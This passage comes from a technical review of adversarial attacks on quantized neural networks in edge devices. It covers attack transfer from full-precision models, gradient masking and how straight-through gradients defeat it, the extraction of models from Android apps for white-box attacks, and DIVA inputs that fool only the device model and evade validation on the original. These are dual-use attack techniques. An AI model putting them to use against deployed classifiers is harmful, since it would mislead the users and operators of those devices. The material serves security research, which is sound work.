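The same 8-bit network therefore looks robust or defenseless depending on the attack. The pattern held on the other two datasets, one for detecting people and one for diagnosing disease in coffee plants. The 8-bit person detector's accuracy was 2.2% under AutoAttack and 69.9% under DeepFool.

Rehman and Shafique (2026) found the most complete transfer in *AERIAL*, where they attacked decoders that guess from a person's brain signals (EEG) which of four movements the person is imagining. They used recordings from nine people and trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, from three random seeds each. They simulated 8-bit inference in floating point so that they could run PGD on both the quantized networks and the originals. A check on a real chip gave nearly the same accuracies.

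They measure transfer by comparing the accuracy lost to a transferred attack with the accuracy lost to a direct one:

TE = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that examples made on the full-precision model lower the quantized model's accuracy as much as examples made on the quantized model itself. EEGNet, converted to 8 bits after training, had an accuracy of 57.42% on clean signals, 22.78% on PGD examples made on the full-precision network and 22.57% on those made on the 8-bit network. The transfer efficiency is therefore (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 34.64 / 34.85 = 0.994.

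This ratio may overstate transfer, since both attacks push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, and two attacks that both reduce accuracy to its minimum will look alike. Transfer efficiency was still 0.979 on ShallowConvNet, which is a better test because the same budget reduced its accuracy only to about 42%.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

Quantization shift is the usual explanation for failed transfer. Rounding erases a change that stays inside a quantization bucket and enlarges one that just crosses an edge. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (2022) summarizes earlier findings in these terms: strong attacks transfer from full-precision to quantized models because the error grows, while weak ones may fail to transfer because it shrinks.

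A rough calculation, which is not Costa and Pinto's own, shows that their attacks fall on both sides of this line. Assume that inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the 8-bit network stores them in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039. An ordinary picture has whole brightness levels, so each clean value sits in the middle of its bucket, and a change has to exceed half a step, 0.0020, to survive. Dividing an L2 size by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change per value (the root mean square):

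- DeepFool: 0.08 / √3,072 = 0.0014, which is below half a step
- AutoAttack: 0.17 / √3,072 = 0.0031, which is above it

A change of 0.0014 rounds to zero, while a change of 0.0031 rounds up to 0.0039, so the device receives a perturbation about a quarter larger than the one the attacker made.

The typical change describes AutoAttack's perturbation well because the perturbation isn't concentrated in a few pixels. Costa and Pinto also report the sum of all the absolute changes, 9.35, or 0.0030 per value. That is almost the same as the root mean square, so nearly every value must have moved by nearly the same amount, and nearly every change would survive rounding. DeepFool's changes are less even. Its largest change to a single value averages 0.01, more than two steps, so rounding removes only part of the perturbation.

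Their PGD results show the same effect. As the perturbation budget increased, the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks fell smoothly together. The 8-bit network's accuracy held steady until the perturbation reached a threshold and then dropped in stages, as one would expect if whole groups of values crossed into the next bucket at once.

Costa and Pinto also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. This moves decision boundaries farther from the data, so DeepFool has to make larger changes. On the person detector, the average L2 size of these changes rose from 0.22 to as much as 2.88, or from about a third of a step per value to more than four steps. The larger changes transferred better. Under transferred DeepFool, the 8-bit versions of the adversarially trained networks had lower accuracy than 8-bit networks with other training defenses.

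Input rounding can't fully explain the poor transfer. A 16-bit input has steps of about 0.000015, roughly a hundredth of DeepFool's typical change, so rounding erases almost none of that change. Yet DeepFool left the 16-bit network with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 6.6% for the original. Rounding is an even weaker explanation for Boundary Attack and GeoDA, which transferred badly even though their perturbations are larger than AutoAttack's, more than four times larger in GeoDA's case.

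Like DeepFool, these attacks stop at the decision boundary. DeepFool's change has an L2 size of 0.08, so its 2% overshoot puts the result only about 0.0016 beyond the boundary. Any small difference between the two networks can put it back on the correct side. AutoAttack's PGD components keep raising the loss for as long as the budget and the number of steps allow, and often end up well past the boundary. The L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner is harder to classify because it also looks for a small change. But its changes have more than three times the L2 size of those made by the L2 version, so it probably overshoots by a wide margin in most pictures.

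Transfer between unquantized networks supports this reading. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten full-precision ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Of the adversarial examples that PGD made on one network, 90% also fooled another, compared with 5.5% for DeepFool and 3.9% for Carlini-Wagner. Setting the Carlini-Wagner margin κ to 30 raised its transfer rate to 83%, but also increased the L2 size of the perturbation from 0.18 to 0.99. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar control with DeepFool and got transfer rates of 7% on their digit classifier and 60% on their CIFAR-10 classifier. A low transfer rate for DeepFool is therefore weak evidence that quantization protects a network.

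The quantized network also rounds its activations, which probably does less damage than rounding the input. Activations can lie anywhere in their buckets, not just in the middle. With the same change of 0.0014 and step of 0.0039, a little over a third of them would cross an edge and move by a full step, while the rest wouldn't move, so the average change would still be 0.0014. A neuron in the next layer adds up many of these values, so most of the rounding errors should cancel.

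The EEG attack may have survived quantization because EEG values, unlike pixels, don't start in the middle of a bucket, so a small change can push some of them into the next one. The attack's budget was 0.005 on signals rescaled to a standard spread. If those signals ran from −4 to 4, an 8-bit step would be about 0.03, six times the budget.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to observe quantization shift more directly in *Quantization Aware Attack*. They measured how far an adversarial example moved each layer's output from its clean value, as a fraction of the clean output's size. In ResNet-34 networks with 2 to 5 bits, examples made on the full-precision network moved the outputs much less than examples made on the target itself. They attribute the difference to rounding, but given what they measured, it could equally come from perturbations that point in a less effective direction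 for the target.

### Whether the gradients agree

That second possibility is called gradient misalignment. An attack on the full-precision model follows that model's gradient. If the quantized model's gradient points elsewhere, the attack pushes the input in a direction that matters less to the target, however large the push. Researchers measure the agreement with the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

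cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so gradients with a cosine near 0 agree hardly better than chance.

The results of the three experiments varied widely. Bernhard and colleagues found cosines relatively close to 0 between their full-precision and quantized CIFAR-10 networks, and closest for the network with binary weights and activations. Costa and Pinto reported 0.00 for CIFAR-10 and for the person detector, at both 8 and 16 bits, but 0.99 for the coffee-plant network. Rehman and Shafique found 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet.

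Costa and Pinto's zero cosines are doubtful. They report a cosine of 0.00 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks, yet the PGD curves for the two networks overlap over the whole range of budgets. PGD follows the gradient, so if the gradients were at right angles, examples made on one network should have done noticeably worse on the other.

The rounding errors also seem too small to turn a gradient by 90 degrees. If a layer's weights spread over four standard deviations on either side of zero, an 8-bit step is 0.03 standard deviations and the typical rounding error is less than 0.01. At 16 bits, the error is about 250 times smaller. An outlying weight could make the steps coarser. Costa and Pinto had to convert the quantized networks back to floating point before they could compute a gradient, and something may have gone wrong in that conversion. The 0.99 for the coffee-plant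 network is much closer to what one would expect from converting a single trained network.

The low cosine similarities Bernhard and colleagues found between the gradients are more plausible because their networks don't share weights. Some of the disagreement may also come from the straight-through estimator, which they used to compute the quantized networks' gradients.

Even a low cosine doesn't rule out transfer. Yang and colleagues measured an average cosine of only 0.118 between a full-precision ResNet-34 and 16 targets of various designs, yet attacks from such surrogates often succeeded. A large budget can compensate for a poor direction. On ResNet-8, DeepFool reached the boundary with an L2 change of 0.08, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 1.7. If the boundary were flat, an attacker using the whole budget could cross it with a cosine of only about 0.05. Real boundaries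 curve, so this is only a rough guide.

The best evidence that gradient alignment matters comes from Rehman and Shafique, because they compared two kinds of compression under the same conditions. Removing the smallest half of EEGNet's weights lowered the gradient cosine to 0.921 and the transfer efficiency to 0.963, while converting the network to 8 bits left them at 0.998 and 0.994. The ordering was the same for ShallowConvNet and in all nine people's data. Within a single kind of compression, however, people whose decoders had higher cosines didn't consistently show better transfer, and Rehman and Shafique don't claim a causal link.

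### Why the studies disagree

BIM attacks transferred less well to Bernhard and colleagues' 4-bit network than to the 8-bit EEGNet. A direct attack reduced the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 6%, and a transferred one reduced it to 26%, so the transfer efficiency was 62/82, or 0.76, compared with 0.994 for EEGNet. The two studies differ in data and architecture, but the most likely reason for the gap is that only the quantized EEGNet took its weights from the full-precision model.

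Bernhard and colleagues' own results support this. They also tested networks with quantized weights and full-precision activations, where activation rounding can't erase a perturbation. Attacks transferred about as weakly to these networks as to those with quantized activations. BIM examples left the 4-bit weight-only network with 27% accuracy, compared with 26% when the activations were quantized too. Weight precision hardly mattered either, as the network with 1-bit weights kept 28% accuracy. Only the fully binary network had much higher accuracy, at 64%.

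Bernhard and colleagues didn't report results for a second full-precision network trained from a different seed, which would have shown how much of the loss came from separate training alone. Ravikumar and colleagues' results give some idea. Without quantization, PGD transferred at 90% between their ResNet18 networks, 83% between their VGG11BN networks, and 59% between their plain VGG11 networks. Bernhard and colleagues' network is a plain stack of layers without shortcuts, so it resembles the VGG designs more than ResNet. Training the same network twice could produce a loss of about a quarter even without quantization.

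For an attacker, how far the weights have moved from the version they hold matters more than whether the model was quantized during or after training. Rehman and Shafique also used quantization-aware training, but they used it to fine-tune an already converted network. Transfer efficiency was 0.995 and the gradient cosine was 0.998, no worse than without the extra training.

Bit-width itself affects how well attacks transfer, at least when it drops below 8 bits. Yang and colleagues tested transfer between ImageNet networks of the same architecture, using an iterative attack with momentum and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples from a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled the 8-bit version 99.0% of the time, the 5-bit version 90.3% and the 2-bit version 85.4%. For ResNet-34 the figures were 99.2%, 78.8% and 76.7%. Most of the decline comes between 8 and 5 bits, and going down to 2 bits makes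 little further difference. Such a large budget may hide smaller differences.

Ravikumar and colleagues found no general rule for how weight and activation precision affect transfer, because the trend changed with the dataset and the architecture. They found that rounding the input picture to one or two bits per channel made transfer much harder, but few devices could still do their job after discarding that much of the picture.

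The choice of attack accounts for the rest of the disagreement, and the attacker makes that choice. An attacker targeting an 8-bit device has no reason to use DeepFool when a fixed-budget attack on the same full-precision network works. They could also round the perturbation to whole steps while computing it, or aim for a wider margin. Costa and Pinto's 78.4% for DeepFool reflects that attack's tiny perturbations, so a manufacturer shouldn't quote it as the robustness of the 8-bit network.

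Bernhard and colleagues explored an ensemble defense that relies on attacks transferring poorly between networks. It runs five networks, from full precision down to one bit, and on CIFAR-10 it answers only if at least four agree. Of the Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network, 60% either failed or made the system withhold an answer. The system also withheld an answer for 13% of unmodified test images, and a small device would have to store and run all five networks. If separate training causes most of the weak transfer, networks of equal precision trained from different seeds might give some of the same protection.

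### Attackers who know only that the target is quantized

So far the attacker has known the target's architecture. Yang and colleagues found that when the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the bit-width, a coarsely quantized surrogate often works better than a full-precision one.

They first compared surrogates on ImageNet. With a ResNet-34 surrogate and ResNet-18 targets at six precisions, adversarial examples made on a 2-bit surrogate fooled the targets 93.5% of the time on average, against 85.7% for a full-precision surrogate. The 2-bit surrogate did better against every target, including the 32-bit one. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and ResNet-34 targets, the averages were 83.0% for the 2-bit surrogate and 79.2% for the full-precision one, but the full-precision surrogate did slightly better against the 8-bit target, 82.1% to 81.0%. Because small devices most often use 8 bits,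 the case for using a 2-bit surrogate against them is less clear than the averages suggest.

Their method, Quantization Aware Attack, fine-tunes a 2-bit surrogate for one pass through the training data. The weights stay at 2 bits, while the activations alternate between quantized and full-precision from one batch to the next. The attack then alternates in the same way at each step, so a perturbation has to work on both versions of the surrogate. Yang and colleagues kept the weights' precision fixed because the statistics that the network uses to normalize its layers differ too much between 2-bit and 32-bit weights for training to work well.

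The CIFAR-10 tests covered 11 quantized networks with 1 to 8 bits, using the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD on an ordinary ResNet-20 surrogate succeeded 56% of the time on average, and the new method raised this to 79%. With a ResNet-56 surrogate, the average rose from 42% to 81%. Against an 8-bit MobileNet-V2, a design meant for phones, success with the ResNet-20 surrogate rose from 62% to 85%.

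Yang and colleagues partly credit better gradient alignment, but the average cosine similarity with the targets' gradients rose only from 0.118 for a full-precision surrogate to 0.125 for their method. Another possible explanation is that alternating between the two versions discourages perturbations that exploit quirks of a single network. Combining a 32-bit and a 2-bit surrogate should have a similar effect, yet in their tests these combinations did worse than the new method on all but one target.

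The attacker still needs training data for the same task and enough computing power to fine-tune a network, but doesn't need to know the target's quantization scales or exact bit-width, or to query the device.

### Patches and universal perturbations

Rounding can disrupt small perturbations. An adversarial patch avoids this problem because it can change a few pixels by any amount. The patch is a visible square that an attacker could print and stick on an object, so it falls outside the perturbation budgets used above.

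In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made patches using full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on versions quantized to 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. A 6×6 patch covers 3.5% of the image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
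| ResNet-20 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 86.6 | 78.5 | 75.8 | 84.5 | 72.5 |
| VGG-19 | 88.2 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 88.2 | 91.0 |
| AlexNet | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 89.0 |

Lower precision weakened the patch on ResNet-20 and strengthened it on AlexNet, while the other two networks showed no steady trend. Patches also worked across architectures. One made on ResNet-20 fooled an 8-bit VGG-19 76% of the time. A patch moved by 18 pixels in each direction still fooled the 8-bit VGG-19 82% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need to place it precisely.

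Guesmi and colleagues found that the patch produced strong activations in the first layers at every precision, though they were more diffuse at 2 bits. They also report better gradient alignment for patches than for PGD perturbations, but the cosine was still low, at 0.28 for 8 bits. The size of the pixel changes is probably a simpler explanation for why patches transfer, since a pixel that goes from black to white moves through 255 input steps, which is too large a change for rounding to remove. Their comparison of patch sizes deserves less weight because the success rates for 8×8 and 10×10 patches are identical at all five precisions, which looks like a copying error.

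An attacker can also prepare a patch once and use it on many scenes. The same is true of a universal perturbation, a faint pattern that fools the network when added to almost any picture. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, point out that universal perturbations suit attacks on small devices because the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one each time the camera's view changes. They compared a full-precision ResNet-18 with pruned versions and with 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Universal perturbations transferred poorly between the full and the pruned networks, and the effects of compression differed enough between the two datasets that the researchers advise against general conclusions.

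## What does an attacker gain from having the exact quantized model?

The gain depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. Someone who already has the full-precision parent of an 8-bit network gains very little, as the near-perfect transfer on EEGNet showed. The gain is larger when the developer trained the quantized network separately. Carlini-Wagner examples made on the full-precision network reduced the accuracy of Bernhard and colleagues' 4-bit CIFAR-10 network to 32%, while examples made on the 4-bit network itself reduced it to 5%. An attacker whose only alternative is a similar network from the web gains even more. With the exact model, an attacker can also look for inputs that fool the device but not the network its developer uses for testing.

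With the integer weights, scales and zero-points, an attacker can compute the network's output for any input and can therefore check every adversarial example before using it. Finding an adversarial example is harder, because the usual attacks follow a gradient and the integer model doesn't have a useful gradient. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can get around this.

### How rounding misleads an attack

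Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three causes of gradient masking: shattered gradients, which come from operations without a useful derivative; stochastic gradients, which come from randomness in the model; and gradients that vanish or explode in a long computation. Rounding shatters gradients, and some binary networks also have vanishing gradients.

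The earlier example, in which the output is three times x rounded to steps of 0.02, shows the difficulty an attacker faces. Over many steps, the output rises by about 3 for each unit of x, and this is the slope the attacker wants to find. The table compares ways of finding it in the middle of a bucket and just below the bucket's upper edge at 0.51. A finite difference compares the outputs at x − h and x + h.

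| Method | Slope at x = 0.500 | Slope at x = 0.5095 |
|---|---|---|
| True derivative | 0 | 0 |
| Finite difference, h = 0.001 | 0 | 30 |
| Finite difference, h = 0.04 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight-through estimator | 3 | 3 |

The narrow finite difference gives 0 when both probes fall in the same bucket, and a slope ten times too steep when they fall on either side of a bucket edge. The wide finite difference spans several steps and gives the correct slope. The straight-through estimator does too in this easy case, but it is less reliable in deep networks.

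A real network has thousands of activations that cross bucket edges at different points, so its loss has many flat stretches and jumps. With 8-bit activations, the jumps are small and frequent, and the loss should be almost smooth at the scale of an attack that changes pixels by several brightness levels. One-bit activations make the jumps much larger.

### Apparent robustness that depends on the attack

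Bernhard and colleagues attacked their networks directly with three methods that used straight-through gradients (FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner) and two that used only the network's scores (ZOO and SPSA). ZOO probes one pixel value at a time, while SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all of them at once in random directions, here by 0.01, and averages the results over many such changes. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had an L∞ budget of 0.03. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column covers networks with 1- to 4-bit weights and full-precision activations.

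| Direct attack | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 4-bit | Weight-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 66 | 19 | 18 | 11–19 |
| BIM | 7 | 66 | 6 | 6 | 6–8 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 5–6 |
| SPSA | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 56 | 83 | 73 | 0 |

SPSA cut the fully binary network's accuracy to 16% with the same budget as FGSM and BIM and less information. Testing with only FGSM and BIM would have made the network seem robust. An attack that doesn't use the model's gradients shouldn't beat one that does, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result among the signs of gradient masking.

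Carlini-Wagner's 11% looks even worse for the binary network, but it is harder to compare because this attack has no fixed budget. Its successful perturbations had an average L∞ size of 0.08 on the binary network, well over twice the limit for BIM, and 0.04 on the full-precision network. The binary network may therefore have a little real robustness as well as masked gradients. SPSA was also less effective against the binary network on SVHN, where it left 40% accuracy, compared with 79% for BIM.

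With 2 to 4 bits, the gradient attacks worked about as well as on the full-precision network, but ZOO mostly failed. ZOO did reduce accuracy to 0% on every network where only the weights were quantized, so the rounding of activations must be stopping it. Bernhard and colleagues attribute ZOO's failure to the two errors in the table of slopes, because its small changes either stay within a bucket and produce no signal or cross an edge and produce a huge one.

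They also noticed that ZOO's successful perturbations had an average L2 size of only 0.10 to 0.24 on the 1- to 3-bit networks, compared with 0.72 on the full-precision network. They take this to mean that ZOO, when it works, estimates the true gradient better than the straight-through estimator does. A simpler explanation is that ZOO succeeded only on pictures already close to the decision boundary. Their reading also doesn't fit the 4-bit network, where the average was 1.09.

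An attacker with the exact weights could also avoid using gradients. Bernhard and colleagues describe an earlier attack that turns a binary network into a mixed-integer linear program and uses a solver to find adversarial examples. It works well on handwritten digits but takes too much computing time for large networks.

Costa and Pinto report gradient masking at 8 bits too. Their 8-bit ResNet-8 kept 82.3% accuracy when they attacked it directly with Square Attack, a random search that keeps changes if they increase the classifier's error. Accuracy fell to 29.9% when they ran the attack on the 32-bit version and transferred the examples to the 8-bit model. They also estimated gradients by finite differences and found that 88.2% of the entries were zero at 8 bits, 72.7% at 16 bits and 70.2% at 32 bits. The 32-bit figure suggests that quantization doesn't cause most of the zeros. These results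 show that rounding hampers attacks that rely on the model's outputs. They don't show that it stops every attacker who has the weights, because neither test involved straight-through gradients.

Rehman and Shafique used straight-through gradients and found no sign of gradient masking at 8 bits. PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at all four perturbation budgets they tried on the full-precision EEGNet, and transferred attacks were never stronger than direct ones on the 8-bit versions.

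### Overconfident binary networks

Binary networks can also defeat gradient attacks by making overconfident predictions. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights, some of which also had binary activations, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.0% accuracy, and 20 random restarts lowered this only to 59.3%. More PGD steps didn't help, and examples transferred from a full-precision network worked better than those computed directly on the binary one.

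They traced the failure to the loss. Let p be the probabilities that the network gives to the classes, y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. The gradient is then

∇ₓℓ = (p − y)ᵀ J

If the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, p equals y and the gradient is zero, whatever J is. Suppose the correct class's score is 200 higher than every other class's. The other classes then get probabilities of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer stores p − y as zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

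The remedy is to multiply all the scores by a positive number β before computing p. With β = 0.01, a lead of 200 becomes 2, and in a two-class problem the correct class gets a probability of 0.88. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so an example that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. β can't be too small, because it also multiplies J. One version of the attack sets β from the average singular value of J, a measure of how strongly the network amplifies small changes, and keeps the probability of the correct class at most 0.99. The other version tries a range of values on each picture and picks the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the input.

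The table gives percentage accuracy under ordinary PGD and under the first version of the improved attack.

| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | PGD with rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 0.01 |

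Rescaling made little difference to adversarially trained networks. A ResNet-18 with binary weights went from 41.3% to 40.8% accuracy under attack, so its robustness probably isn't an illusion of this kind. Rescaling added almost no computation to PGD. It also beat Square Attack, which left the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations at 21.5%.

Surprisingly, Gupta and Ajanthan's networks with only binary weights showed gradient masking, although those that Bernhard and colleagues trained did not. This is probably because Bernhard and colleagues kept the first and last layers in full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary. A full-precision last layer can learn to keep the scores moderate. In their ImageNet experiments, Gupta and Ajanthan also kept these two layers in floating point and added scaling factors to the others, and ordinary FGSM and PGD succeeded completely.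 The 8-bit networks on most devices have scales in every layer, so an attacker probably won't need this correction for them.

### Whether gradient attacks on integer models are possible

Costa and Pinto ran no gradient attacks directly on their integer networks because they thought TensorFlow Lite Micro's varying number formats ruled this out, and that converting the network to floating point first would turn the attack into a transfer attack. Huckelberry and colleagues similarly wrote in 2026 that the lack of exact gradients has effectively eliminated white-box attacks from the testing of such devices.

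Existing software adds to this impression. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools don't directly support computing gradients for quantized models. This hinders defenders too, because some methods for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviors an attacker has planted in a network) need gradients.

The exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker wouldn't want it. The varying formats don't seem to be a serious obstacle, because the model file stores every scale as a fixed number that a simulation can use.

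The remaining obstacle is the rounding, and Athalye and colleagues described a general way to handle it in 2018. In their method, backward pass differentiable approximation, the attacker computes the model's output as usual but replaces any step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The straight-through estimator is the simplest version.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on attackers being unable to use the model's gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. One of the six replaced pixel values with discrete codes, which resembles quantization, and its accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

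They also found that the rounding has to stay in the forward computation. Using the smooth approximation in both directions made the attack completely ineffective against one defense and many times weaker against another. An attacker who only converts integer weights to floating point removes the activation rounding from both directions, so Costa and Pinto's description of this as a transfer attack is fair. That description doesn't fit an attack that computes the quantized model's output at each step and uses the approximation only for the gradient. However, 8-bit rounding distorts a network much less than those defenses did, so removing it from both directions may weaken the attack only slightly.

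Rehman and Shafique kept the rounding in their simulation. Its predictions matched those of TensorRT, Nvidia's runtime, on a small Jetson computer for 95% to 98% of clean and attacked signals. TensorRT ran some layers in 32-bit floating point, so this level of agreement may not hold for a microcontroller that uses only integers.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on edge devices, also says that gradient masking gives a false sense of security. It says transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized networks than against others. This is hard to reconcile with the image experiments, where transferred attacks usually worked best on the full-precision network used to create them.

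### Converting models from phone apps

In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) built a tool, REOM, that automatically converts a device's model file into a model that supplies gradients. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models. TensorFlow Lite runs networks but doesn't compute gradients, so REOM translates the models into PyTorch, which does. Existing tools could translate 16 of the models, and REOM translated 226, or 92.6%. This rate is for all the extracted models, whether or not they used integers.

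REOM uses the scales and zero-points to turn integer weights back into real numbers. It then uses simpler operations to rebuild those that PyTorch can't differentiate. For example, it replaces quantization with dividing by the scale, adding the zero-point and clamping the result to between 0 and 255. This leaves out the rounding, so the result changes smoothly with the input. Some models contain operations that the app's developer wrote or that later software versions dropped. For these, REOM tries standard operations with similar names and accepts one if its outputs nearly match the original's on 100 random inputs. This worked for 6 of 24 such models, and the other 18 were the only failures.

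The outputs of most converted models differed from those of the originals by less than 0.001 of the output range. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points on nine models for which Zhou and colleagues could find public test data.

They used the same nine models to compare two attackers. One ran PGD on the converted model, while the other looked online for a pretrained network with a similar structure and weights, fine-tuned it for the task and attacked that instead. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified pictures that fooled the app's model after an untargeted attack, for four of the nine models and two perturbation sizes.

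| Task | Converted model, size 0.01 | Similar network, size 0.01 | Converted model, size 1.0 | Similar network, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 89.0 | 4.6 | 99.7 | 10.2 |
| Plants | 72.3 | 2.6 | 99.9 | 41.4 |
| Insects | 41.8 | 0.6 | 96.3 | 23.9 |
| Skin cancer | 1.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 |

At perturbation size 1.0, PGD on the converted model succeeded at least 96% of the time on every task, compared with 2% to 41% for the similar network. The gap was even wider for targeted attacks, at 72% or more against 11% or less. Zhou and colleagues emphasize the ImageNet model, where success rose from 10% to 89% with a perturbation a hundred times smaller. That result is less representative, because the smallest perturbation fooled less than 3% of pictures on four of the nine models.

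The perturbation sizes are puzzling. Zhou and colleagues describe them as L2 distances. In a 224×224-pixel image, a common size for such models, an L2 distance of 0.01 would mean a typical change of about 0.00003 per value. An 8-bit input has steps of 0.0039, so rounding would erase this change. The models may have accepted floating-point inputs, or Zhou and colleagues may have measured distance on another scale. The comparison between the two attackers still holds, but the sizes shouldn't be compared with those in other studies.

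The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the integer weights, because the weaker attacker had a different network rather than the target's full-precision parent. REOM removes the rounding, so it recovers an approximate copy of that parent from the device's file. At 8 bits, that copy is probably almost as useful to an attacker as the exact integer model, and far more useful than a different network that performs the same task.

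### Inputs that fool only the edge model

An attacker who has only the full-precision parent can't easily tell which pictures just one of the two networks will classify correctly. In *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022), an 8-bit ResNet50 classified 70.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 72.1% for the original. The gap is small because larger differences partly cancel. The 8-bit network got 1,510 pictures wrong that the original got right, and 925 right that the original got wrong, which together make up 8.1% of the pictures.

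Their attack, DIVA (differential evasive attack), searches for perturbations that exploit these differences. It maximizes

L = p_original(y | x + δ) − c · p_edge(y | x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation and each p is the probability that a model gives to the correct label y. Raising the first term keeps the original model right, and lowering the probability in the second makes the edge model wrong. The constant c sets the balance and is normally 1. Otherwise DIVA works like PGD, with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. In one example, the original model identified the altered picture as a pineapple with 76% confidence, while the edge model identified it as a cairn, a pile of stones, with 79% confidence.

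The tests used pictures that both models classified correctly before the attack. An attack counted as a success only if the edge model then got the picture wrong and the original still got it right. The ranges cover ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121.

| Attack | Models the attacker has | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the edge model | Edge model | 30.2–50.9 |
| DIVA | Original and edge model | 92.3–97.0 |
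| DIVA | Edge model only | 71.1–96.2 |
| DIVA | Neither | 30.3–77.2 |

Avoiding detection only slightly lowers the attacker's success rate against the edge model. DIVA, which is designed to avoid detection, fooled it 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% for PGD.

An attacker who has only the edge model can build a substitute for the original. Hao and colleagues build a quantized model from the device's scales, zero-points and weights, and use it to compute gradients. They then train a full-precision network of the same architecture to imitate the edge model's outputs, using 12,811 images that weren't in the developer's training set. They run DIVA on this pair, and most of the resulting examples also work on the real pair. The attacker therefore doesn't have to break into the developer's servers, where the original is likely to be better protected. An attacker with neither model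 has to imitate both, which explains the lower success rates in the last row.

Hao and colleagues also tested DIVA on a face-recognition network that could distinguish 150 people. They computed gradients on a version with simulated rounding, converted it to a TensorFlow Lite integer model, and tested the examples on an ARM processor of the kind found in phones. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. This is good evidence that attackers can use gradients against integer models, though TensorFlow Lite on a phone processor differs from TensorFlow Lite Micro on a microcontroller.

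DIVA may be less effective against other quantized networks. The ImageNet networks went through two epochs of quantization-aware training after conversion, which moved their weights away from the originals. More epochs didn't improve accuracy but made the quantized and original models disagree more. A network converted without retraining stays closer to the original, which probably leaves less room for this attack. Adversarial training also makes DIVA less effective. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, PGD's success rate was 10.5% and DIVA's was 12.8% with c = 5. With the best value of c, DIVA's rate was about ten points above PGD's.

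Checks on the original model miss these inputs because DIVA selects for ones that the original classifies correctly and the quantized model does not. A company may have thousands of versions of a network on phones and cameras with different chips, so, as Hao and colleagues point out, its engineers typically validate and debug using only the original. If a customer reports a misidentified picture, an engineer who runs it through the original gets the correct answer and has little reason to suspect an attack. Running the picture through the customer's version as well would reveal the problem. On DIVA's examples, the two models' confidence in the correct label differed by 57 to 72 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 on ordinary pictures.

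## What can an attacker do with only queries to the device?

An attacker who can only feed inputs to a device and read its answers can still fool an 8-bit network on most pictures, even if each answer is just a label. This takes either many queries for each picture, often with a larger perturbation, or one large batch of queries to train a surrogate. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 and coffee-plant networks of Costa and Pinto, attacks that use confidence scores reduced accuracy much less than attacks that use only the label, probably because the networks round the scores. But on their 8-bit person detector, one score-based attack substantially reduced performance, while the label-only attacks had no effect.

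### Attacks that use the scores

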